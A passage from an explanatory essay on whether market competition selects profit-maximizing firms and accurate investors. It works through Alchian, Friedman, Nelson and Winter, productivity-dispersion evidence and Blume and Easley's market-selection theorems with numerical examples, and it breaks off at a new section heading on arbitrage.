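Stephen Enke, a colleague who had urged Alchian to publish the theory, published a stronger version in 1951. He claimed that where firms actively compete, only those that have "almost or completely" optimized their position, through luck or skill, will survive in the long run (quoted in Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Economists could then make predictions about the industry as if every firm knew how to maximize its profit.

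Competition can have this effect by lowering prices. If machine bakeries keep expanding, the price of a batch falls to 108, and a bakery with costs of 109 can't survive. Bakeries then have no margin for error, so doing better than most rivals is no longer enough to stay in business.

In an essay on method, Friedman (1953) used selection to defend the assumption of profit maximization in general. He argued that a firm will prosper and expand if its behavior happens to be consistent with maximizing its returns, and will otherwise lose resources and survive only with outside money. This holds whether the manager decides by calculation, habit or chance. Like Alchian, Friedman dismissed interviews with businessmen, saying they were about as useful as asking eighty-year-olds why they have lived so long.

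Enke limited his claim to firms in active competition, but even there it may fail if the firms are few. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power can outlast its rivals by giving up some of its profit to reduce theirs by more. Suppose two firms with no production costs each sell 40 units at a price of 40, and the price falls by 1 for every extra unit sold. Each earns 1,600, and neither could earn more by changing its own output. If one expands to 60 units, the price falls to 20, so that firm earns 1,200 and its rival earns 800. The rival's best response is to cut its output to 30, which would still earn it only 900. If each firm needs 1,000 to stay open, the rival closes and the firm that expanded survives.

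### What carries success forward?

In 1952, the economist Edith Penrose objected to any comparison of firms with organisms. She thought a theory of firms had to include the motives of the people who run them, above all the desire for profit. She also feared that the comparison would make the growth of big business seem natural and inevitable. Levallois notes in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* that she cited John D. Rockefeller, who had likened a growing business to a prize rose that blooms because the gardener sacrifices the buds around it.

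Alchian replied that his theory did not depend on biology, and that he had added the comparison because readers of an early draft thought it would help. The bakery example supports him, since it requires only arithmetic. But the comparison does point to a gap in the theory. Natural selection changes a species because offspring inherit their parents' traits. According to Levallois, Penrose, Sidney Winter and later Geoffrey Hodgson all saw it as a serious weakness that Alchian did not make clear what takes the place of inheritance in a firm.

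Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms whose method makes them grow by 10% a year, and half from firms whose method makes them shrink by 10%. If every firm keeps its method, the better method accounts for 88% of output after ten years. If every firm picks a method at random each year, the better one always accounts for about half. Firms still grow and shrink, but their growth doesn't make the better method more common.

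Alchian's answer was that imitation plays the part of heredity. This requires firms to recognize which of a rival's habits made it successful. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked under what conditions selection would lead to profit maximization. In *An evolutionary theory of economic change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Winter proposed that a firm's routines are what persist. Routines depend largely on knowledge that employees can't fully put into words, so they tend to last within a firm but are hard for other firms to copy exactly. Firms that are doing badly search for new routines, and this search plays the part of mutation.

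Nelson and Winter also described a case in which Friedman's conclusion holds. In that case, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, have access to the same technology, and face fixed prices. Profit maximizers then have the most to reinvest and come to dominate the industry. The result depends on fixed prices because, if prices could change, the most profitable way to run a firm might change as the industry changed.

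### Profit maximizers that go bankrupt

In Friedman's version of the claim, firms behave as if they maximized their *expected* returns, the average over all possible outcomes. Unlike "maximize profit", that is a definite rule, but a firm that follows it may not survive. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, proved that in their model such a firm is certain to go bankrupt eventually.

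The firm has a cash reserve, and its earnings vary randomly. The owner can withdraw money at any time, and the firm fails if the reserve reaches zero. Profit is the average value today of everything the owner will withdraw. If the owner withdraws a constant amount that is less than average earnings, then:

chance of never failing = 1 − e^(−2 × (*m* − *w*) × *y* ÷ *s*)

Here *m* is average yearly earnings, *w* is the yearly withdrawal, *y* is the starting reserve and *s* is the variance of yearly earnings. Suppose a firm starts with 100 and earns 10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 (a variance of 400), and the interest rate is 5%.

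| Owner withdraws | Chance of never failing | Value today of withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 0 |
| 6 a year | 86% | 113 |
| 8 a year | 63% | 142 |
| Everything above a reserve of 84 | 0% | 216 |

The last rule maximizes profit. Cash kept in the firm insures it against a run of losses, but each additional unit adds less protection than the one before. Once the reserve reaches 84, another unit is worth more to the owner as a withdrawal than as insurance, so the owner takes it. The reserve therefore never exceeds 84, and a run of losses will eventually wipe it out. An owner who withdraws 6 a year lets the reserve grow, and the larger it gets, the less likely a run of losses is to exhaust it.

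A firm can attract investors without maximizing profit. Suppose investors will accept any firm that offers them at least 110 for every 100 they put in. The owner who plans to withdraw 6 a year can still raise the money, because the firm is productive enough to offer 113 without maximizing profit. Dutta and Radner showed that if new firms of both kinds keep entering, profit maximizers eventually make up a negligible share of the industry. The exception is when anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because competition for funds then drives out owners with other goals.

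But the profit-maximizing firm in this example would last about 120 years on average, so we can infer little from the result about an industry that is 30 years old. The model also leaves out takeovers, which could remove a manager who hoards cash.

### When efficient firms lose to inefficient ones

In 1957, the economist Tjalling Koopmans made the more general objection that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximization, economists should model selection itself, because it leads to profit maximization only in certain circumstances. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modeled selection in an economy without randomness, where prices depend on what firms produce and firms grow only by reinvesting their earnings.

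Part of Friedman's claim holds in this economy. If a firm consistently earns a lower return than a profit-maximizing rival with equally patient owners, its share of the capital shrinks to zero. But patient owners reinvest more, so a patient owner with a slightly worse method can outgrow an impatient one with the best method.

But the survivors may not produce what people want. Suppose one firm makes mostly bread, another makes mostly butter, and people want to eat them together. If the bread firm has too much capital, it bakes so much bread that the price collapses, and it loses money. It then has less to invest, so next time there is too much butter. In one version of this example, the economy would be at equilibrium if the bread firm had about 54% of the capital, but its share swings between 36% and 79% forever. The swings occur when a 10% rise in the amount of bread relative to butter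 cuts the relative price of bread by more than about 21%.

Blume and Easley then considered four firms, of which only firms 1 and 2 are efficient. Splitting 100 units of input between firms 1 and 2 in the right proportions yields 30 units of bread and 76 of butter, while firm 4 would get 30 and 70 from the same input. To see why the inefficient firms might still win, suppose that input costs 1 per unit and that firms reinvest everything they earn. The last two columns show how each firm's capital changes over two rounds. Steady prices are 1 for both goods. Swinging prices are 2 for bread and 0.2 for butter in the first round, and the reverse in the second.

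| Firm | Bread per unit of input | Butter per unit of input | Capital, steady prices | Capital, swinging prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | × 1.21 | × 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 | × 1.10 | × 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 | × 1.10 | × 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | × 1.00 | × 1.08 |

Firm 4 does worst when prices are steady and best when they swing. A specialized firm loses most of its capital in its bad round, so it has little left to invest when its product becomes expensive.

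In Blume and Easley's simulations, firm 4 survives alongside the efficient firms once a 10% rise in the relative supply of bread lowers bread's relative price by about 23%. If the same rise lowers the price by about 56% or more, only firms 3 and 4 survive. A newcomer with firm 1's technology and a third of the economy's capital would then lose everything. If firms 1 and 2 merged, they could divide their capital sensibly and drive out firms 3 and 4, but as separate firms they have no way to coordinate.

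These simulations show that selection can favor inefficient firms, but not that it often does. Few pairs of goods are such strong complements, and real firms can borrow. If all investors forecast prices correctly, they would never fund firms 3 and 4, but then the economy would be efficient from the start, and selection would not be the cause. If some investors are wrong, their money can keep inefficient firms open until it runs out.

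### How much of each claim is left?

Alchian's method works well in the case that is worst for Friedman. Someone who knew how Dutta and Radner's firms go bankrupt would correctly predict that the oldest ones have cautious owners and large reserves. But the bread and butter example is a problem for Alchian too. In his Chicago example, the gas never runs out, however many travelers take the road. If it did, the best road would depend on how many others had chosen it, and knowing where the gas stations are would not be enough. His method is therefore most reliable when the conditions for survival don't depend much on who survives. For example, the wage increase raises costs more for hand bakeries than for machine bakeries, no matter how many of each are left.

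Friedman's claim is strongest when applied to waste. If two bakeries make the same bread with the same equipment and one throws away a tenth of its flour, the wasteful one will probably shrink, provided that its owner is no more patient than the other's and nobody keeps lending it money. An economist can reasonably assume that such waste becomes rarer over time, but would have to measure how quickly. The claim gives much weaker support for assuming that firms choose the best level of risk, or that an industry of survivors produces the right mix of goods. Friedman was right that a baker's account of their own decisions is poor evidence against profit maximization, but survival is not strong evidence for it.

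## How fast does competition remove inefficient firms in practice?

In surveys of factories, economists have found very large differences in how much plants in the same industry produce from the same inputs. If competition quickly removed wasteful firms, the bakeries still open, for example, would all get about the same amount of bread from the same flour, labor and ovens.

### Twice the output from the same inputs

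Productivity is output per unit of input. Output per worker is the simplest measure, but a plant can score well on it just by using more machines. Economists therefore often use total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs together:

productivity = output ÷ (capital^*a* × labor^*b* × materials^*c*)

The exponents usually come from each input's share of costs. If materials account for half of costs, *c* is 0.5, and 10% more materials should raise output by about 5%.

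*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in a typical narrow US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In an industry where this gap is one standard deviation above the average, the ratio is about 2.3. Fox and Smeets found an average ratio of 3.27 across eight Danish manufacturing and service industries.

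Syverson cites ratios above 5 for China and India, from work by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow. These are not directly comparable with the U.S. ratio of 1.92. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2008) applied one method to all three countries and found ratios of about 5 in China and India and 3.3 in the United States.

Not all of this gap is waste. Productivity is whatever the measured inputs don't explain, so a plant with unusually skilled workers or good machines can look more productive than it is. But Syverson reports that more productive plants are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have studied. Selection therefore favors more productive plants, as Alchian and Friedman expected, but plants with a wide range of productivity stay in business.

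### Efficient plants and profitable plants

Most surveys record a plant's revenue but not how much it produced. Suppose two concrete plants use the same inputs. One makes 120 truckloads and sells them at 90 each, and the other makes 100 and sells them at 108 each. Both take in 10,800, so they look equally productive, although the first makes 20% more concrete.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying eleven fairly uniform products, including bread, plywood and concrete, for which the US census recorded both revenue and physical output. Plants that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less. Technical efficiency and strong demand both helped a plant survive, but demand mattered more. An inefficient concrete plant with loyal customers nearby could therefore outlast a more efficient one that lacked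 them.

This is consistent with Friedman's argument, which was about profit. But it means an economist can't assume that an industry's surviving plants are the least wasteful.

New plants also charged less than established ones, so studies based on revenue had underestimated the new plants' efficiency. *The Slow Growth of New Plants* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2016), a later study of commodity-like products, found that new plants stay small for years because they lack customers, not because they are less productive. A better production method therefore can't gain market share faster than the plants using it can find buyers.

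### Capital in the wrong plants

Competition can also work without closing any firms, by moving workers and capital to plants that use them better. Hsieh and Klenow estimated how much productivity China and India lost because this shift had not happened.

They start with two firms that have the same technology but different access to credit. Suppose a state bank lends to the first at 5%, while the second has to borrow at 15%. Each invests until its last unit of capital earns just enough to pay the interest. Moving 100 units of capital from the first firm to the second would then reduce the first firm's output by about 5 and raise the second's by about 15. The economy therefore produces less than it could, even though neither firm is badly run.

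In Hsieh and Klenow's model, a plant with lower costs expands, which lowers its price, until it earns no more revenue per unit of input than its rivals. If some plants still earn more, something must be stopping them from growing. Hsieh and Klenow measured these gaps within narrow industries and calculated how much productivity would rise in China and India if the gaps there shrank to the size of those in the US in 1997.

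| Country | Year | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1998 | 50% |
| China | 2001 | 37% |
| China | 2005 | 30% |
| India | 1987 and 1991 | about 40% |
| India | 1994 | 59% |

Output would eventually rise by more than productivity, because higher productivity would attract investment. They estimate that the 30% productivity gain for China in 2005 could have increased manufacturing output by 67%.

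State ownership was one obstacle to removing inefficient firms in China. State-owned plants earned about 41% less revenue per unit of input than private domestic ones, as if subsidies were keeping them open. Their share of all plants fell from 29% in 1998 to 8% in 2005. Some of the worst closed, and the survivors improved considerably. Hsieh and Klenow attribute 39% of China's progress over those years to the shrinking gap between state-owned plants and the rest.

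India made no such progress, even though the government abolished licensing for many industries in 1985 and 1991, possibly because it kept limits on firm size in some of them. Among industries freed from licensing in 1991, those with size limits had larger gaps between plants afterward.

### How much of the loss is real?

These estimates depend heavily on the model. Hsieh and Klenow assumed that buyers don't switch very readily between competing products. When they assumed more switching, the estimated gain from removing all gaps in China rose from 87% to 184%. Errors in the surveys matter too, because a plant that overstates its revenue looks as if it should be bigger. Hsieh and Klenow tested for such errors in several ways, but the results were inconclusive.

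Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2020), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, detected some of these errors by comparing how fast plants' revenue and inputs grow. Suppose a plant earns 100 from 100 units of input, but the survey always overstates its revenue by 50. If the plant doubles in size, its recorded revenue rises from 150 to 250, or 67%, while its inputs rise by 100%. If the plant had really been earning 150, its revenue would have doubled too. So if revenue grows unusually slowly relative to inputs at the plants that look most productive, part of their advantage is probably measurement error.

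Correcting for measurement error in the survey data reduced the potential gains from moving resources by 20% in India and 60% in the United States. In the uncorrected data, US manufacturing appeared to have fallen from three fifths of its potential output to one third between 1978 and 2013, which would have put it below India. After the correction, the United States was above two thirds and ahead of India in all but one year. This supports Hsieh and Klenow's ranking of the countries, but shows that raw survey data can greatly exaggerate how badly an economy allocates its resources. The method misses errors proportional to plant size, so the true correction could be larger.

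Better surveys also would not show how much a plant gains from one more unit of input, which may be little even if the plant earns a lot per unit on average. To measure that gain, researchers need plants to expand for reasons unrelated to how productive they are. Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2026), in *Misallocation in Firm Production*, used public contracts in Ecuador that the government assigned by lottery. They estimated that losses from misallocation among the firms were only 1.6%, and that the usual assumptions would have given a figure at least ten times larger.

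Some experiments suggest larger gains from moving capital between firms. On a World Bank blog, Jeremy Majerovitz describes his work with David Hughes on very small businesses in Sri Lanka, some of which received grants at random. They estimate that moving capital to the businesses that would gain most from it would raise total output by 22%. Very small businesses may find it harder to borrow than firms that bid for public contracts, which could explain some of the difference between the estimates.

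Even real gaps do not always mean that competition has failed. Bergquist, Lashkari and Verhoogen (2026), in *Wedges*, point out that some would exist even in the best possible allocation. For example, a machine should stay where it is if moving it to a better plant would cost more than the extra output is worth. Ghatak and Mookherjee (2025), in *Misallocating Misallocation?*, add that many gaps result from market failures, such as lenders' lack of information about borrowers, and that policies that make people better off can widen them.

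### Free advice for Indian weavers

A randomized trial gives more direct evidence that firms can leave profitable improvements unused despite competition. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) covers 17 cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. Many of their plants had no routine for maintaining looms, recording defects or tracking yarn. The researchers listed 38 standard practices and found that the plants followed only about a quarter of them.

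Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the experiment. They stayed four more months at randomly chosen plants to help fix the problems. Productivity at those plants rose 17% relative to the others in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the full advice were opening more plants. The researchers estimated that the advice would have paid for itself in about a year at market prices. The sample was small, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the advised plants were better to begin with.

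The practices were not secret, and competition had had plenty of time to spread them. According to Bloom and colleagues, they had not spread mainly because owners either did not know about them or did not believe they would be profitable. An owner who thinks the plant's quality matches its neighbors' sees no reason to record defects and does not copy better-run rivals. Alchian expected good methods to spread through such copying.

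Competition also did little to remove inefficient firms. High tariffs kept out foreign cloth, and new firms had trouble raising money. Well-run firms had trouble expanding because owners feared that outside managers would steal from them and trusted only relatives to run a plant. The number of adult men in the owner's family predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

Most of the researchers returned to the plants about nine years after the trial. The advised plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time, but they were still well ahead of the other plants. Many practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. The limited spread between firms fits Nelson and Winter's view that routines are hard to copy, while the dropped practices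 show that firms can also lose good routines.

### When the threat is enough

Iron ore mines near the Great Lakes improved much faster, and most of the improvement came from mines that stayed open. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity? Lessons from the Dramatic Recovery of the U.S. and Canadian Iron Ore Industries*, explains that these mines had sold to local steel mills for nearly a century without foreign competition. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago for much less than the local price.

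Output per hour of work had barely changed in the previous decade, but it doubled within a few years. Schmitz traced most of the gains to new work rules. Union contracts had strictly divided jobs, so a machine operator had to wait for a specialist to make even a simple repair. Once the contracts allowed operators to do more of the repairs, the mines needed fewer people and their machines spent less time idle.

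Unlike the bakeries that never responded to a wage increase, the existing mines changed their methods for fear of closing. Counting only closures would therefore miss most of the effect of competition, and assuming that the mines already minimized their costs would rule it out. The mines also had an advantage over the Indian weavers because mine managers could see which rules wasted time and needed only the workers' agreement to change them.

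### Why selection can take decades

Closures alone remove inefficient firms very slowly. In Hsieh and Klenow's data, a plant that earned about 63% less revenue per unit of input than another was only 1.1 percentage points more likely to close in China and the United States, and 1.9 points in India. Suppose these are yearly differences, half of all plants are of the weaker kind, and new plants come in the same mix as existing ones. Closures would then take about a century to reduce the weaker plants' share to a quarter, or more than fifty years at the Indian rate. Errors in the data probably make the link between productivity and closure look weaker than it is, but even if the true difference in closure rates were three times as large, the same reduction would take decades.

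Competition reduces inefficiency faster when efficient plants also grow. In all three countries, plants that earned more per unit of input tended to add inputs faster, most clearly in the United States. China's allocation of resources improved by about 2% a year between 1998 and 2005. At that pace, China would have needed about 13 more years to match the United States.

New firms also take years to approach the size of established ones. A presentation by Lucia Foster cites a 1988 study by Timothy Dunne, Mark Roberts and Larry Samuelson, which found that a new US manufacturing firm produced about 35% as much as the average existing firm in its industry. The figure rose to 54% after five years and 92% after ten, presumably in part because the smallest newcomers closed.

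Many productivity advantages fade before then. According to Syverson, a plant typically keeps 60% to 80% of its lead or lag from one year to the next. At that rate, half of a lead would be gone in about one and a half to three years. Survey errors exaggerate this fading, since a plant that looks good by mistake one year will probably look ordinary the next. But a firm that is ahead because of one good manager may lose its advantage before it takes many customers from its rivals. Selection is more likely to work on differences that last for decades, such as a richer ore deposit or a location closer to customers.

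## Do markets take money away from investors with wrong beliefs?

Selection might work much faster in financial markets than among firms, because an investor can lose a fortune in an afternoon, while an inefficient factory can stay open for decades. Friedman made this argument about currency speculators in a 1953 article on exchange rates. The Market Monetarist's *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3* explains that he expected speculators who bought overvalued currencies and sold undervalued ones to lose money and leave the business. Those who remained would push exchange rates toward their fundamental values.

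In the 1960s, Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama extended the argument to stocks. In passages quoted by Blume and Easley, Cootner reasoned that better forecasters would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would increasingly influence prices. Fama thought that enough sophisticated traders could stop bubbles from forming.

Even if mistaken speculators disappear, the rest don't necessarily make prices steadier. In *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, Ljungqvist gives an example in which currency speculators make exchange rates more volatile by buying strong currencies and selling weak ones. Several conditions must also hold for mistaken investors to disappear in the first place.

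### Average returns and growth

The investor with the highest average return does not necessarily end up the richest. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker pays even money. A gambler starts with 100 and bets the same share of their wealth on heads every round.

| Share bet each round | Average return per round | Wealth after 60 heads and 40 tails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 450 |
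| 20% | 4% | 749 |
| 40% | 8% | 78 |
| 100% | 20% | 0 |

A gambler who bets 40% has twice the average return of one who bets 20%, but will probably lose money over 100 rounds. The 40% gambler's average final wealth across every possible series of tosses is about 220,000, but nearly all of that comes from very rare series with far more than 60 heads.

Gains and losses multiply from round to round, so long-run growth depends on the average change in the logarithm of wealth. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets pay even money, betting 20% of wealth on heads each round maximizes that average. Economists call the strategy of maximizing it the Kelly rule, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly. A gambler who divides all their wealth between the outcomes follows the rule by betting on each in proportion to its probability. In this example, betting 60% on heads and 40% on tails has the same result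 as betting 20% on heads and keeping the rest.

Mistaken investors can earn higher average returns than accurate ones by taking more risk, as in De Long, Shleifer and colleagues' *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders*, but they may still not survive.

### Two bettors and one coin

In a market, investors bet against each other, so the odds depend on what they believe and how rich they are. Suppose Ruth knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, while Sam thinks it is fair. Each starts with 100 and bets all of their wealth every round, splitting it between heads and tails according to how likely they think each is. The bets go into a pool, and after the toss Ruth and Sam divide the pool in proportion to how much each bet on the correct outcome.

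In the first round, Ruth bets 60 on heads and Sam bets 50, so 110 of the 200 in the pool is on heads. A claim that pays 1 if the coin lands heads therefore costs 0.55, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. If it does land heads, Ruth ends up with 109 and Sam with 91. If it lands tails, Ruth has 89 and Sam has 111. Heads multiplies the ratio of Ruth's wealth to Sam's by 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.8, so:

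average growth in ln(Ruth's wealth ÷ Sam's wealth) = 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.020 per round

This quantity is the relative entropy of Sam's beliefs, which measures how far they are from the true probabilities. At this rate, Ruth will be a hundred times richer than Sam after about 230 rounds, and the price of the claim on heads will be 0.599. Because of luck, Sam still has a 37% chance of being ahead after ten rounds and a 6% chance after 230.

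If Sam believes the probability is 58%, the average growth falls to about 0.0008 per round, and a hundredfold gap takes about 5,600 rounds to develop. Sam's error is a fifth as large, but the gap takes about 25 times as long to reach that size.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, point out that wealth moves between such bettors exactly as Bayes' rule shifts probability between competing hypotheses. A statistician who considered Ruth's and Sam's beliefs equally likely, and then saw one heads, would give Ruth's a probability of 54.5%, which is also her share of the wealth at that point.

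Blume and Easley note that this kind of selection can't make prices more accurate than the best-informed investor. It can even make them less accurate. Suppose the true probability of heads is 60%, and two equally rich bettors believe it is 50% and 70%. The price starts at the correct value, 0.60. But the bettor at 50% is very slightly closer to the truth, as measured by relative entropy, so after tens of thousands of rounds that bettor will probably have almost all the wealth, and the price will be close to 0.50. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that selecting the most accurate investor removes the benefit of averaging opposite errors.

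If the two bettors were equally far from the truth, neither would disappear. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *The Market Organism* that the price would then swing between their beliefs forever.

### What the theorems require

In 1992, Blume and Easley proved that if everyone saves the same share of their wealth, an investor who follows the Kelly rule with correct beliefs eventually owns everything. But Sandroni (2000) points out in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that if nobody follows that rule, the investors who prosper most are not necessarily those who predict best. An investor's portfolio also depends on how much risk they are willing to take.

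Sandroni let investors choose how much to save, and found that among equally patient investors, only those whose forecasts are correct, or become correct quickly enough, survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to a broad class of economies that meet three conditions:

- Markets are complete, meaning that investors can bet for or against every possible outcome.
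- Total wealth is bounded, meaning that it neither grows without limit nor shrinks to zero.
- All investors are equally patient.

If at least one investor has correct beliefs, those who stay wrong eventually lose everything, and prices converge to what they would be if everyone were right.

Surprisingly, investors' attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. The reason involves marginal utility, the benefit that a person gets from spending one more unit. In complete markets, equally patient investors trade until:

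Sam's marginal utility ÷ Ruth's marginal utility = constant × (probability Ruth gave to what has happened ÷ probability Sam gave to it)

Ruth's beliefs fit the tosses better, so the right-hand side eventually grows without limit. Ruth can't spend more than the whole economy has, so her marginal utility can't fall to zero. Sam's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which means Sam's spending falls toward zero.

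How cautious the bettors are affects only how long this takes. The figure of 230 rounds applies when doubling someone's spending halves their marginal utility. If both bettors were more cautious, so that doubling their spending cut their marginal utility to a quarter, a hundredfold gap in spending would take about 460 rounds to develop.

Attitudes to risk mattered in the 1992 result because saving rates were fixed. When investors choose how much to save, their saving can make up for a portfolio that is too cautious or too bold to grow as fast as possible.

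### When mistaken investors save more

Patience can outweigh accuracy. Blume and Easley combine the two in a survival index:

survival index = ln(patience) − relative entropy of beliefs

Patience here is the value a person places on a benefit in the next round, as a fraction of its value now. In the coin example, it equals the share of wealth that a bettor saves. Suppose Ruth saves 95% each round and Sam, who thinks the coin is fair, saves 98%. The logarithm of Sam's wealth relative to Ruth's then grows by an average of about 0.011 per round, so Sam will be a hundred times richer than Ruth after about 420 rounds. The price of the claim on heads will approach 0.50, even though Ruth knows the true probability. If Sam believed the probability of heads was 58%, saving 95.1% would be enough for his wealth to outgrow Ruth's.

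Economic growth can also help mistaken investors. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) cites a 2008 article by Hongjun Yan in which selection fails because total wealth grows without limit or shrinks to zero. In a growing economy, people expect to be richer later, so how much they save now depends on how willing they are to wait for even more. Someone who is willing enough can survive despite worse beliefs. This is a serious limitation because real economies grow. But in Blume and Easley's version of the problem, the effect of growth cancels out if everyone has the same preferences, and survival again depends on how accurate their beliefs are.

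The theorems also assume that a person's total satisfaction is the sum of their satisfaction in each period, which ties their dislike of risk to their reluctance to postpone spending. In a 2020 paper, Jaroslav Borovička dropped this assumption and found that investors with wrong beliefs can survive alongside accurate ones, or even end up with nearly all the wealth. For example, optimists who dislike risk but are willing to wait may save more because they expect high returns.

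Incomplete markets can have a similar effect. Blume and Easley give an example in which the only asset doubles an investor's money every round. Suppose Ruth knows this, but Sam thinks it triples the money. With the preferences Blume and Easley assume, Ruth saves 25% of her wealth each round and Sam saves 37.5% of his. If they start with equal wealth, Ruth has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten rounds.

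Sam is wrong about the asset, but Ruth can't profit from the mistake because there is no way to bet on the asset's return. Blume and Easley have a more complicated version in which allowing such bets would drive out the optimist. They admit the example is contrived. In a 2002 draft of *If You're so Smart*, they add that pessimists can also save too much, since some people save more when they expect low returns. Without knowing people's preferences, it is therefore hard to predict which mistakes will survive in an incomplete market.

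### Can overconfident investors take over?

In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) reached the opposite conclusion from Friedman. Noise traders trade on beliefs that carry no real information. In the model, they underestimate how much returns vary, so they take too much risk and earn more on average than rational investors. It could be almost certain that they would end up with a large share of total wealth, even though they also spend more.

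Blume and Easley object that prices are set outside the model, so the two groups never really trade with each other. If overconfident investors owned most of the market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and rational investors might profit by betting against them.

Their other objection is that De Long and colleagues' argument works only for an infinitely large group. Suppose each gambler has their own coin and can bet at even money. In an infinite group, enough members are always lucky that the group's wealth grows by 8% a round if everyone bets 40%, compared with 4% if everyone bets 20%. But in any finite group that bets 40%, every member eventually falls behind gamblers who bet 20%, and so does the group as a whole.

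This objection is correct in the long run, but it may take a very long time to apply. A rough calculation suggests that, with a million gamblers in each group, a few lucky members would keep the reckless group ahead for about 2,000 rounds. The objection about fixed prices is more damaging because it applies from the start.

### How long is the long run?

Selection is especially slow when the evidence is noisy, as it is in the stock market. Suppose yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20%, and Sam overestimates the average return by 2 percentage points. If Ruth and Sam both bet in proportion to their beliefs, the logarithm of the ratio of Ruth's wealth to Sam's grows by an average of 0.02² ÷ (2 × 0.2²), or 0.005, a year. At that rate, Ruth would need about 140 years to become twice as rich as Sam, and about 920 years to become a hundred times as rich. Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial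 Markets* also examines the speed of selection.

Over such long periods, investors have time to learn. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of learner. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible probabilities and revises how likely each one is after every outcome. A no-regret learner doesn't need such a list. It tries to keep its regret low, which is how far the logarithm of its wealth falls short of what the best fixed bet in hindsight would have achieved.

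Easley and colleagues proved that an investor survives only if their regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount. A Bayesian whose list is finite and includes the truth meets this condition. If Sam starts out thinking 50% and 60% are equally likely, Ruth can never become more than twice as rich as Sam. But if Sam's list contains only 50% and 58%, Sam will become confident in 58% and eventually lose everything to Ruth, or to any no-regret learner.

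A simple no-regret learner bets (heads so far + 1) ÷ (rounds so far + 2) of its wealth on heads. On average, it would overtake a bettor stuck at 58% after about 4,200 rounds. It would also fall behind Ruth, but so slowly that she would need about 41,000 rounds to become 100 times as rich. In theory, the learner's share of the wealth shrinks toward zero in a market with Ruth, but in practice the learner could do well for a very long time.

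Easley and colleagues showed that a Bayesian who randomly gives new evidence slightly too much or too little weight may never settle on stable beliefs, even if these errors average zero. If the true probabilities change, a Bayesian who was almost certain of the old ones will also be slow to adapt. The researchers propose switching to a no-regret strategy when the Bayesian one falls too far behind.

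### Survival and influence on prices

Friedman's argument assumes that investors who lose their money also lose their influence on prices. In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (a working paper, later a 2006 article), Kogan, Ross and colleagues argue that investors' survival in the market and their influence on prices are independent.

An investor with little wealth can have a large effect on the price of a claim that almost nobody else wants. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and investors with 99% of the wealth know this. The rest believe its probability is 10%. If everyone bets in proportion to their beliefs, a claim that pays 1 if the event happens will cost about 0.0011, which is 11 times its correct price.

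In this example, the effect fades as the mistaken investors lose their wealth. But Massari explains that it can last forever in models like Kogan's, where people don't spend anything until the end. This happens when the mistaken investors are overconfident about assets that pay out only in extremely unlikely events.

Massari found that prices can also become accurate while the accurate investors disappear. In Massari's example, an urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Each round, someone draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same color, and investors bet on the color. Skilled investors can see inside the urn, so they always know the odds. Each unskilled investor has a fixed belief about the chance of red. There are infinitely many of them, and their beliefs cover every value between 0 and 1.

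If people don't dislike risk too much, the unskilled group eventually holds all the wealth. Together, its members bet as if they knew the odds, and they save more because each expects high returns from their own predictions. The members who survive are those whose fixed belief happens to match the long-run share of red draws. Nobody can identify them at the start, because that share depends on the luck of the early draws.

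## Why can prices stay wrong when some traders know better?

Mistaken investors may take centuries to lose their money, but informed investors could correct prices much sooner by trading against them. If a share worth 100 sells for 90, anyone who knows its value can buy it and profit when the market corrects the price, and their buying pushes the price up. Economists call trading against a mispricing in this way arbitrage. Friedman and Fama both relied on it. If arbitrage works, prices can be accurate even when most traders are mistaken.

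A share bought at 90 may fall to 80 before it rises to 100. An investor who has to sell at 80 loses money despite being right about what the share is worth.

### A safe asset that becomes risky

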